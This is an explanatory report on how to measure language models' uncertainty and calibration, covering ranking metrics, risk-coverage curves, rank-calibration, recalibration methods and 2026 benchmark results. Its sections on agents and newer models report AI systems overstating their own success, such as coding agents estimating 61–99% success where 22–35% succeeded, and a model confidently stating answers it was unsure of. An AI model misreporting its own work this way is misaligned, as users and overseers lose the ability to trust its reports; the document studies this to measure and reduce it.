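A predictor that reads only the question gives every answer to that question the same score, so its AUROC within questions is always 0.5. It can still be useful for routing questions to different models, but it can't choose the best of several answers. If the test has one answer per question, λ is zero, and even a very high AUROC might reflect only the difficulty of the questions. The tester can then check whether the score improves on a predictor that sees only the question.

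Combining datasets causes a similar problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on an easy dataset and 30 of 100 on a hard one. Method X has an AUROC of 0.80 on each dataset and also 0.80 overall, because its scores for right and wrong answers look the same on both. Method Y has an AUROC of only 0.60 on each dataset, but 0.84 overall, because it gives every answer in the hard dataset a higher uncertainty than any answer in the easy one. Method X is better for anyone who works with just one of the datasets, so the separate results should come first.

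### The risk-coverage curve

Someone who uses a score to filter answers needs to know how many errors will get through. The *coverage* is the share of answers that the user accepts, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among them. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the user accepts answers in order of increasing uncertainty. In the table, accepting only the first six answers gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 17%, down from a risk of 40% when the user accepts every answer.

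The first three answers have no separate entries because they have the same entropy, so no threshold can accept one without the others. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one implementation nevertheless treated tied cases as separate steps. With that implementation, the curve would start at a risk of 100% if C came first in the file and at zero if C came third.

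Even with a good AUROC, filtering out uncertain answers can discard many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. This loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The method in *LProp* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.81 with Qwen3 and 0.90 with Qwen2.5, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 for semantic entropy. AUROC differed more between the models than between the methods, so comparisons between methods should use the same answers.

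Many papers summarise the curve by its area, the AURC, which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. The most confident errors add the most to this area because they are included even at low coverage, where each error is a larger share of the answers. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in 500th place.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that the worse system can therefore get the better AURC. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a method with lower accuracy and a lower AUROC got the better AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A faulty answer key could distort a test of language models in the same way.

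They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of answers, instead of by the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve, the AUGRC, has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In the example, the AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14. A perfect ranking would give 0.08 and a random one 0.20. An error in first place has only twice the weight of an error in the middle, less than it has in the AURC. When Traub and colleagues replaced the AURC with the AUGRC in a comparison of 13 scores for image classifiers, the top three scores changed on five of six datasets.

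Both areas also depend on accuracy, so an accurate model can get a good result with a useless uncertainty score. This dependence is appropriate when comparing complete systems, because users benefit from fewer errors whatever the cause, but it is misleading when comparing only the uncertainty scores of different models.

### Spearman correlation and its ceiling

The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of two sets of values. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy. In the table, A, B and C are tied for ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets rank 2. Among the labels, the six correct answers share rank 3.5 and the four errors share rank 8.5. The Spearman correlation between entropy and error is 0.43.

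This correlation gives nearly the same information as an AUROC of 0.75, though it may look much weaker. When the labels are only right or wrong, the Spearman correlation follows from the AUROC and the accuracy in two steps.

1. The average uncertainty rank of the wrong answers exceeds that of the correct answers by N(AUROC − ½). In the example, the averages are 7 and 4.5, and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.
2. The correlation between a quantity and a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two group averages, times √(a(1 − a)), divided by the standard deviation of the quantity. The ranks from 1 to N have a standard deviation of about N/√12 if there are no ties.

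Putting these together gives

Spearman = (2 AUROC − 1) √(3a(1 − a)).

For the example, the formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.43 because there are only ten answers and three are tied. The square root is the upper limit, even for a perfect ranking with an AUROC of 1.

| Accuracy | Spearman, perfect ranking | Spearman, AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.31 |
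| 95% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The highest possible Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error depends on the model's accuracy. A correlation of 0.50 is close to the maximum on a dataset where the model is right 90% of the time, but only moderate where it is right half the time. It is therefore misleading to compare Spearman correlations across datasets of different difficulty or models of different accuracy. The AUROC's maximum does not depend on accuracy.

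The ceiling exists because the score ranks the correct answers among themselves, while the labels treat them all as equal. A score with only two values, one for correct answers and one for errors, would have a Spearman correlation of 1. A score that separated them just as perfectly but gave every answer a different value would get only 0.52 at 90% accuracy. Walz and colleagues avoid the ceiling by dividing the covariance of the ranks by the variance of the labels' ranks alone, which gives exactly 2 AUROC − 1 for right-or-wrong labels. Success rates estimated from several samples have a different ceiling, which depends on the noise in the estimates.

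### Why a good ranking does not make 80% mean 80%

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and the Spearman correlation unchanged. For example, squaring the confidences of the two-group predictor from the first section turns 0.9 and 0.4 into 0.81 and 0.16. The AUROC stays at 0.79, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.15 and the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.178.

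*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. So none of the three measures can show whether answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rounding can change all three by creating ties. If a program rounds both 0.94 and 0.86 to 0.9, it loses their order.

### When errors have a size

When a model's answer is a number, such as an estimate of a city's population, its uncertainty score may be a predicted standard deviation σ for the error. Researchers often test this score by computing the Spearman correlation between σ and the absolute error, but even perfectly correct uncertainties produce a modest correlation.

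Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, used simulated errors to show that even correct uncertainties can correlate weakly with individual errors. For each uncertainty σ, they drew one error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The Spearman correlation between σ and the size of the error was about 0.55 over a wide range of uncertainties and 0.31 when σ ran from 0.5 to 1.5, which they considered more realistic for chemical data. When they averaged 100 errors for each σ, the correlation over the wide range rose to 0.99.

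Each observed error is a single random draw, so a prediction with lower uncertainty can easily have the larger error. If one prediction has a σ of 1 and another a σ of 1.5, the first has the larger error 37% of the time. Even if the second σ is 3, the first error is larger 20% of the time. If all the predictions in a dataset have similar uncertainties, the correlation between uncertainty and error must therefore be low, even if the uncertainties are accurate.

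Rasmussen and colleagues calculate what the correlation should be for the uncertainties at hand:

1. Keep each predicted σ and draw a simulated error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Calculate the Spearman correlation between σ and the absolute simulated errors.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times, and record the average and standard deviation of the results.
4. Compare the observed correlation with this expected value.

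They applied this to random forests (models that average many decision trees) that predicted a chemical property of 5,000 test molecules. For a model trained on 100 molecules, the observed correlation was 0.11 and the expected one was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A correlation of 0.11 is hard to interpret alone, but comparing it with the expected value shows that the uncertainties and errors do not match.

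The expected correlation depends on the scale of the uncertainties, so it can differ from the observed correlation even when the ranking is good. For one neural network, the observed correlation was 0.23, higher than the expected 0.13. The predicted uncertainties covered too narrow a range, so the simulated errors were too similar. After the researchers refitted the scale, the expected correlation rose to 0.24, while the observed one stayed at 0.23.

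A higher correlation doesn't always mean better uncertainties either. On another chemical dataset, one method had an observed correlation of 0.41 and an expected one of 0.56, because it greatly overestimated its high uncertainties. A second method had an observed correlation of only 0.22, but this was close to its expected value of 0.27. The first method might still be better for picking out the most reliable predictions, since its low uncertainties were fairly accurate.

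Alternatively, the tester can sort the predictions by σ, divide them into bins and compare the root-mean-square error in each bin with the root-mean-square σ. If the uncertainties are calibrated, the plotted points should lie on the diagonal, as in a reliability diagram. For the random forest trained on 150,000 molecules, the Spearman correlation was only 0.14, yet errors in the most uncertain bin were nearly twice as large as in the least uncertain one. The plot also showed that the low uncertainties were too low and the high ones too high, which a single correlation cannot show. Binning doesn't require the simulation's assumption that errors follow a normal distribution.

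The choice of test cases can greatly change the correlation. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a model on inputs between −4 and 4. The correlation was 0.05 on new inputs from the same range, but 0.65 on inputs between −6 and 6, some of which required the model to extrapolate.

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) advise against using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainties in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, partly because it was only 0.03 for the true distribution of the data in a synthetic test. But numerical integration gives about 0.54 for the noise they describe. Their own measure of how well uncertainty sorts the errors also improved considerably from constant to varying noise, so the near-zero value is weak evidence against Spearman correlation.

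### Rank-calibration

Answers to open-ended questions can be partly correct, so a grader may give each one a quality score such as ROUGE-L instead of marking it correct or incorrect. Calculating an AUROC then requires a threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and the choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA using ROUGE-L. The negative log-probability of the answer looked worse than the other uncertainty scores at thresholds below 0.2, but it was the best at thresholds above 0.8.

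Their alternative, *rank-calibration*, requires that average quality falls as uncertainty rises. Write g(u) for the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. A score U is rank-calibrated if, for every value u,

P(U ≤ u) = P(g(U) ≥ g(u)).

For example, answers at the 10th percentile of uncertainty should be at the boundary of the top 10% in average quality. The *rank-calibration error* (RCE) is the average absolute difference between these two percentages. To estimate it, the tester sorts the answers into bins of equal size and compares each bin's uncertainty rank with its quality rank. The table uses five invented bins, from the least to the most uncertain.

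| Bin | Average quality | Share of other bins with lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with equal or higher quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The RCE is the average gap, which is 0.10. An *indication diagram* plots each bin's quality percentile against its uncertainty percentile. A rank-calibrated score follows the line from the top left to the bottom right. Here, bin 2 falls below the line because its answers are worse than their low uncertainty suggests, and bin 3 rises above it. In an indication diagram for TriviaQA, a score called eccentricity gave high uncertainty to many good answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. Eccentricity had an RCE of 0.151, compared with 0.038 for the negative log-probability.

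These reversals limit how a score can be recalibrated. For right-or-wrong labels, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly decreasing function can turn an uncertainty score into a calibrated confidence only if the score is rank-calibrated. Otherwise, the tester can replace each score with the average quality in its bin, which can change the order. In one test of semantic entropy with GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, this lowered the RCE from 0.209 to 0.047. AUROC averages over all pairs, so it doesn't show where the reversals occur.

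However, the RCE ignores how much the bins differ in quality. If the five bins had accuracies of 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58, the RCE would be zero, but the AUROC would be about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Treating the qualities in the table as accuracies gives an AUROC of about 0.71, even though the RCE is higher. When accuracies are this close, sampling noise can also change the order of the bins. In theory, an uninformative score has an RCE of 0.5, but with 20 bins in random order the estimate would average only about 0.35. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse the statistical behaviour of their estimate.

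Walz and colleagues reanalysed these experiments with the *coefficient of monotone association* (CMA), a measure of discrimination that also needs no threshold. The CMA is the weighted share of answer pairs in which the better answer has lower uncertainty. It includes every pair that differs in quality and gives more weight to pairs further apart in the quality ranking. The CMA equals the AUROC when answers are labelled only right or wrong, and a value of 0.5 means that uncertainty ranks the answers no better than chance.

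Across 180 combinations of model, dataset, quality score and uncertainty score, the CMA was only loosely related to the RCE. For Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA with ROUGE-L, the negative log-probability had the lowest RCE of five scores, at 0.024, but three of the others had a higher CMA. The CMA is better for comparing how well scores separate good answers from bad ones, while the indication diagram helps find where a particular score goes wrong.

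### Matching the measure to the decision

Two uncertainty scores with the same AUROC can suit different tasks. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong. Score A ranks ten of the errors as the most uncertain answers and scatters the other ten at random among the correct answers. Score B ranks 40 correct answers as the most confident and leaves the remaining 60 answers in random order. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. A reviewer who checks the ten most uncertain answers will find ten errors with score A and about three with score B. A user who accepts the 40 most confident answers without checking them will accept four or five errors with score A and none with score B.

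| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Choose an uncertainty score before knowing how people will use it | AUROC on the same answers |
| Check or reject a fixed share of answers | Selective risk at that coverage |
| Compare complete systems over many possible thresholds | AUGRC |
| Pick the best of several answers to one question | AUROC within questions |
| Send difficult questions to a stronger model | AUROC between questions |
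| Rank answers of varying quality | CMA, with an indication diagram to find reversals |
| Predict the size of numerical errors | Error and σ compared in bins, or Spearman with its simulated reference |
| Calculate an expected cost from a stated probability | Calibration near the threshold, as well as a ranking measure |

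## What calibration tests of current language models show

Most calibration tests published in 2026 found that language models are overconfident when they state a percentage, especially on hard questions and long tasks. The percentages often still helped predict which attempts would succeed. Calibration error depended so much on the questions that the same model could look almost calibrated on one benchmark and badly overconfident on another.

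### Forecasts for open mathematical problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on problems with no known answer. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its probability of settling each one, which was at least 50% in every case. It then worked on all of them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

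| Stated probability | Problems | Mean probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The mean forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103, which gave an ECE of 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, while a forecast of 0.103 for every problem would have scored 0.093.

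The forecasts were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 0.75 and five of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the AUROC of an uninformative forecast would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.714 is only about two standard deviations above chance. Several of the solved problems also shared a method of proof, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from nine independent successes.

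The model chose problems it considered solvable, which probably increased its overconfidence. Even if its estimates for all open problems were noisy but right on average, a list of the problems with the highest estimates would contain many it had overrated. The 51-point gap therefore applies to problems the model picks as solvable, and might be smaller for problems a mathematician picks.

### Agents that predict their own success

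Agents show similar overconfidence on tasks with many steps. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded the confidence agents stated with each action in long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate whether a coding attempt had succeeded, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files.

| Test | Mean confidence | Success rate |
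|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, halfway through | 77% | 31% |
| Long tasks, at the end | 65% | 31% |
| Coding, GPT after the attempt | 73% | 35% |
| Coding, Gemini after the attempt | 77% | 22% |
| Coding, Claude after the attempt | 61% | 27% |

In the long tasks, the ECE fell from 0.46 halfway through to 0.34 at the end. Both figures match the difference between mean confidence and success rate, which means the agents were overconfident in nearly every bin. In the coding test, Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

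*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with all three prompting methods it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already chosen instead of looking for faults in it. The coding test fits this explanation, since an adversarial review of the finished work gave the best calibration for every model. Neither result establishes the cause, because long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes it doesn't notice.

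Tests of agents also have to separate foresight from simpler clues to whether a run will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target at each step as the probability that the whole run will succeed, given the run so far. It warns that a score pooled over all steps mixes foresight with task difficulty and the number of steps already taken. Lin and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and pooling the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. One plausible reason is that easy runs end early, so most runs that reach step 40 are going badly.

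### ConfidenceBench

Current models look much better on some shorter tasks. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, looking up words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. They asked each of 15 models every question three times. The prompt asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and explained that 25 meant a random guess.

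The table shows some of the results. The fourth column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score a model would get if its confidence were always equal to its overall accuracy.

| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
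| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more answers right, while Claude's confidence was more informative. Compared with giving every answer the same confidence, Claude's stated confidence lowered the score by 43% and Gemini's by 28%. Claude also had a lower smooth ECE, 0.059 against Gemini's 0.115.

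The researchers compared every model with a score of 0.1875, which a random guesser with 25% accuracy would get by always reporting 25% confidence. Five models did worse. For a model with a different accuracy, a better baseline is the score it would get by always reporting its own overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than 0.1875 but beat this second baseline, so its confidence was useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence gave no information beyond its overall accuracy, and Flash-Lite did much worse than the second baseline.

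The best ECEs are too close together to rank. A perfectly calibrated model that spread its confidences evenly would still have an average ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions with ten bins, so an ECE of 0.069 could be mostly due to chance. Running the test three times does not solve this, because each run used the same questions. The human result comes from one person, who had internet access and one minute per question.

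### Which source of confidence works best

Stated percentages did far worse when Matta and colleagues compared three sources of confidence on one model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers.

| Source of confidence | Root-mean-square calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated after the answer | 0.778 | 0.559 |
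| Probability of "True" when asked to check the answer | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Share of the 16 samples that agree with the answer | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The model stated a confidence close to 1 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. Agreement among samples varied across the whole range and separated right answers from wrong ones much better, although its error of 0.251 is still large.

Müller and colleagues found the same ranking in a larger study with 685,000 long answers. They took 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics datasets, sampled ten answers to each, and tested up to 20 openly available models. Agreement among the answers gave the most reliable confidence estimates. The percentages that models stated had no meaningful relation to accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, but were somewhat better in reasoning models, especially the gpt-oss family. Multiplying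 the confidence of individual tokens failed because the product approached zero in long answers.

These results seem to contradict ConfidenceBench, where several models stated useful percentages. The studies differed in at least two ways. ConfidenceBench tested larger commercial models, and its prompt explained what the numbers meant. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. For a small open model, the evidence favours sampling, though it requires generating ten or more answers instead of one.

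### Humanity's Last Exam and the effect of difficulty

The most widely reported calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI calculates a root-mean-square calibration error from each model's stated confidence but ranks the models by accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the company's February 2026 results. The last column of the table below is the sum of the accuracy and the error.

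| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77% | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

The last column adds each model's accuracy to its calibration error. A model's mean confidence can't exceed this sum, because neither the ECE nor the root-mean-square error can be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. If the model is overconfident by a similar amount in every bin, its mean confidence is close to the sum. The sums differ by only 16 points, while accuracy differs by 42, so most of the fall in calibration error from 80% to 50% could have come from better answers, with little change in confidence.

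If a model's confidence stays high, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises on harder benchmarks. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero on questions where its accuracy is 90%, 0.40 where its accuracy is 50%, and 0.85 where its accuracy is 5%. The model is overconfident on the harder questions, and a user who trusted the 0.9 would be misled. But the higher ECE does not show that the model is worse at judging its answers to those questions, because a constant confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on easy questions either.

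A method can also have a low calibration error when its confidences say little about which answers are correct. Müller and colleagues show two diagrams from their own results in which the method with the lower ECE had confidences that were not meaningfully related to correctness. Almost all its confidences were high and most of its answers were right, so the averages matched. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models in the study by Matta and colleagues, is an extreme case. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000 on 200 SimpleQA questions, apparently because it got every answer wrong and always reported a confidence of zero.

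Faulty reference answers may inflate the measured errors on Humanity's Last Exam. According to the encyclopedia article, the research group FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this. If so, a model that answered 90% of these questions correctly would be marked right on only about 63%. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page announced a revised set of questions in September 2026, for use when models approach the highest score the original questions allow.

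### What developers report about newer models

Calibration figures for the newest models are harder to find than accuracy figures. Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on a version of the exam called Diamond, but its summary ranking does not include calibration error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. That review dates from about May 2026 and does not cover later releases.

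Anthropic reports related behaviour in two system cards. In one, it found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that it was unsure about. In the other, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. A calibration test would add the probabilities needed to decide which of those extra answers to accept.

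### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but considerably worse calibrated afterwards. Post-training is the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

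The GPT-4 result measured the probabilities of the answer letters, so it does not show how post-training affects stated percentages. Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison with open models and found a similar decline in calibration, though its size varied. Models trained to follow instructions tended to put almost all their probability on one letter. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral did too, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning models put more probability on the other letters and were better calibrated. The differences depended more on the developer than on model size, so the researchers suspect they come from details of training, which the developers do not publish.

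*Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can make calibration worse still. An experiment by Finlay and colleagues, who trained the same 30-billion-parameter model in several ways, suggests that the choice of reward matters. Rewarding only correct answers raised the model's ECE from 0.137 to 0.162 on mathematics and from 0.248 to 0.400 on graduate-level science questions. When they added a reward based on the Brier score, the ECE on mathematics fell to 0.029. The Brier score favours reporting 0.6 rather than 1 when an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, whereas a reward for correct answers alone ignores the reported confidence.

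Post-training can also improve calibration while making a model's confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version that Nvidia had trained further on human preferences. They measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers on 200 questions. The calibration error was lower in Nvidia's version, at 0.325 compared with 0.365, but the AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than guessing.

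### One model, different questions

Calibration depends on both the confidence score and the set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench and a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.46 on Humanity's Last Exam. The two measures use different formulas, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. The model was roughly calibrated on ConfidenceBench and badly miscalibrated on Humanity's Last Exam.

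The same problem can occur within a single benchmark when opposite errors on different topics cancel, as they did for history and arithmetic in the first section. On ConfidenceBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and word lookup but slightly underconfident about the unknowable questions. Many models reported 25% confidence on those questions but guessed right considerably more often, presumably because some options were more plausible than others.

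Calculating the signed gap for each topic would reveal such errors if there were enough questions. With 50 questions per topic, chance alone can give the gap a standard deviation of up to 7 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between topics would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark and still be miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong, where accuracy is zero by definition. But the same criticism applies to any model that gives a wrong answer more than zero confidence. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain also looks overconfident if we count only the dry days. The groups that matter in practice are those a user can identify before knowing the answers, such as topics, languages or types of task.

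### Refitting the confidence

If a confidence is wrong in a consistent way, a tester can correct it with a formula fitted to graded answers. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number, T, which is separate from the sampling temperature. For one confidence c, the corrected value is

c′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − c)/c)^(1/T)).

A T above 1 moves all confidences towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. The tester chooses the T that makes the observed grades most probable. In the 1,000-answer example from the earlier sections, that T is about 1.73 if we treat each row as a single confidence.

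| Original confidence | After temperature scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The ECE falls from 0.096 to 0.009 on these answers. The AUROC stays the same.

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across 0.5, so it would not fix the mathematical forecasts, which were all at least 0.5 although only 10% of the attempts succeeded. Even a very large T would only bring the forecasts close to 0.5, leaving a calibration error of about 0.40.

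*Platt scaling* avoids this limit by fitting two numbers, A and B:

c′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)).

Here s can be any score, including an uncertainty score such as semantic entropy, for which A would normally be negative. B can shift all the confidences up or down. Isotonic regression, described earlier for reliability diagrams, can replace a confidence with the accuracy of its group. It is more flexible and therefore needs more data, since a group with three answers could get a corrected confidence of 0 or 1 by luck.

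No correction method is best on every dataset. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two corrections, PS and TS, which are apparently Platt scaling and temperature scaling. On TriviaQA, PS lowered the ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, while TS lowered it only to 0.045. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, TS lowered the ECE from 0.386 to 0.154, while PS lowered it only to 0.363.

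Testing a correction on the answers used to fit it makes the correction look better than it is. If the tester replaces each confidence in the 1,000-answer example with the exact accuracy observed in its row, the ECE on those answers is zero, whatever the true accuracies are. On another 1,000 answers of the same kind, the ECE would average about 0.034, because chance affects both the fitted accuracies and the new ones.

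The tester should therefore fit the correction on one set of questions and calculate the error on another. All the answers to one question should go in the same set, since otherwise the correction would be fitted using information about the test questions. If the tester also compares several corrections and keeps the best, the final result should come from a third set that was not used to choose it.

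### What happens on new kinds of questions

A correction that passes a test on held-out questions from the same source may still fail on questions from elsewhere. Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence and is right on 90% of history questions and 60% of arithmetic questions. A correction fitted to an equal mixture of the two would lower the reported confidence to 75% and pass a test on a similar mixture. But if 90% of users' questions are about arithmetic, the model's accuracy is 63%, and the corrected confidence is 12 points too high.

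Training a model to be calibrated runs into the same difficulty. Finlay and colleagues used mathematics to train their 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, then tested it on other subjects. These are the results for the confidence it stated after reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
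| GPQA, graduate-level science | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The calibration carried over to GPQA but not to SimpleQA. The inequality used for Humanity's Last Exam shows that the training still helped on SimpleQA. Before this training, mean confidence was at most 0.89 on mathematics and at least 0.85 on SimpleQA, so it fell by at most 0.04 while accuracy fell from 75% to 4%. After training, mean confidence was at least 0.79 on mathematics and at most 0.45 on SimpleQA, a considerable fall but still too small. A single calibration error cannot distinguish a model whose confidence responds too little to difficulty from one whose confidence hardly responds at all. Reporting mean confidence at several levels of difficulty would distinguish them.

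A correction based on other evidence may transfer better. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple model to signals from an agent's whole run, such as how its confidence changes between steps. A version fitted on several benchmarks, not including GAIA, had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on GAIA. This doesn't show that it would be well calibrated on every new task.

Many researchers do not test for transfer. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on uncertainty methods for language models. Of the 19 whose methods learned from data, only ten tested them on questions that differed from the training data. They argue that this test should be required. A developer who cannot predict what users will ask can grade a sample of the model's answers to real questions after release, and refit the confidence estimates when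 the gap between confidence and accuracy grows.

### Is calibration the right main criterion?

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that every benchmark should report a calibration score next to its main result. This requires only a confidence and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks already have both or can easily add the confidence. The paper also points out that many research methods depend on confidence. For instance, developers use it to choose training examples, so a model that is confident about its mistakes can pass them on to the next model. Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer reward guessing, so developers have little reason to improve calibration unless someone measures it.

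Matta and colleagues argue that confidence should also be logically coherent, because a calibrated score may still break the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question should add up to 1, and rewording the question should not change them. In their main test, the total of the stated confidences differed from 1 by an average of 5.1, because the model gave several incompatible answers and was almost certain of each. A system that combines such confidences could treat two contradictory claims as nearly certain. A calibration test would also catch this particular failure, because if a model gives six incompatible answers a confidence of 1 each, at least five of them must be wrong.

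One study compared two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?", with questions that asked only the second step and supplied the correct city. The shorter question should be easier, but agreement among 16 sampled answers was lower for it in 31% of cases.

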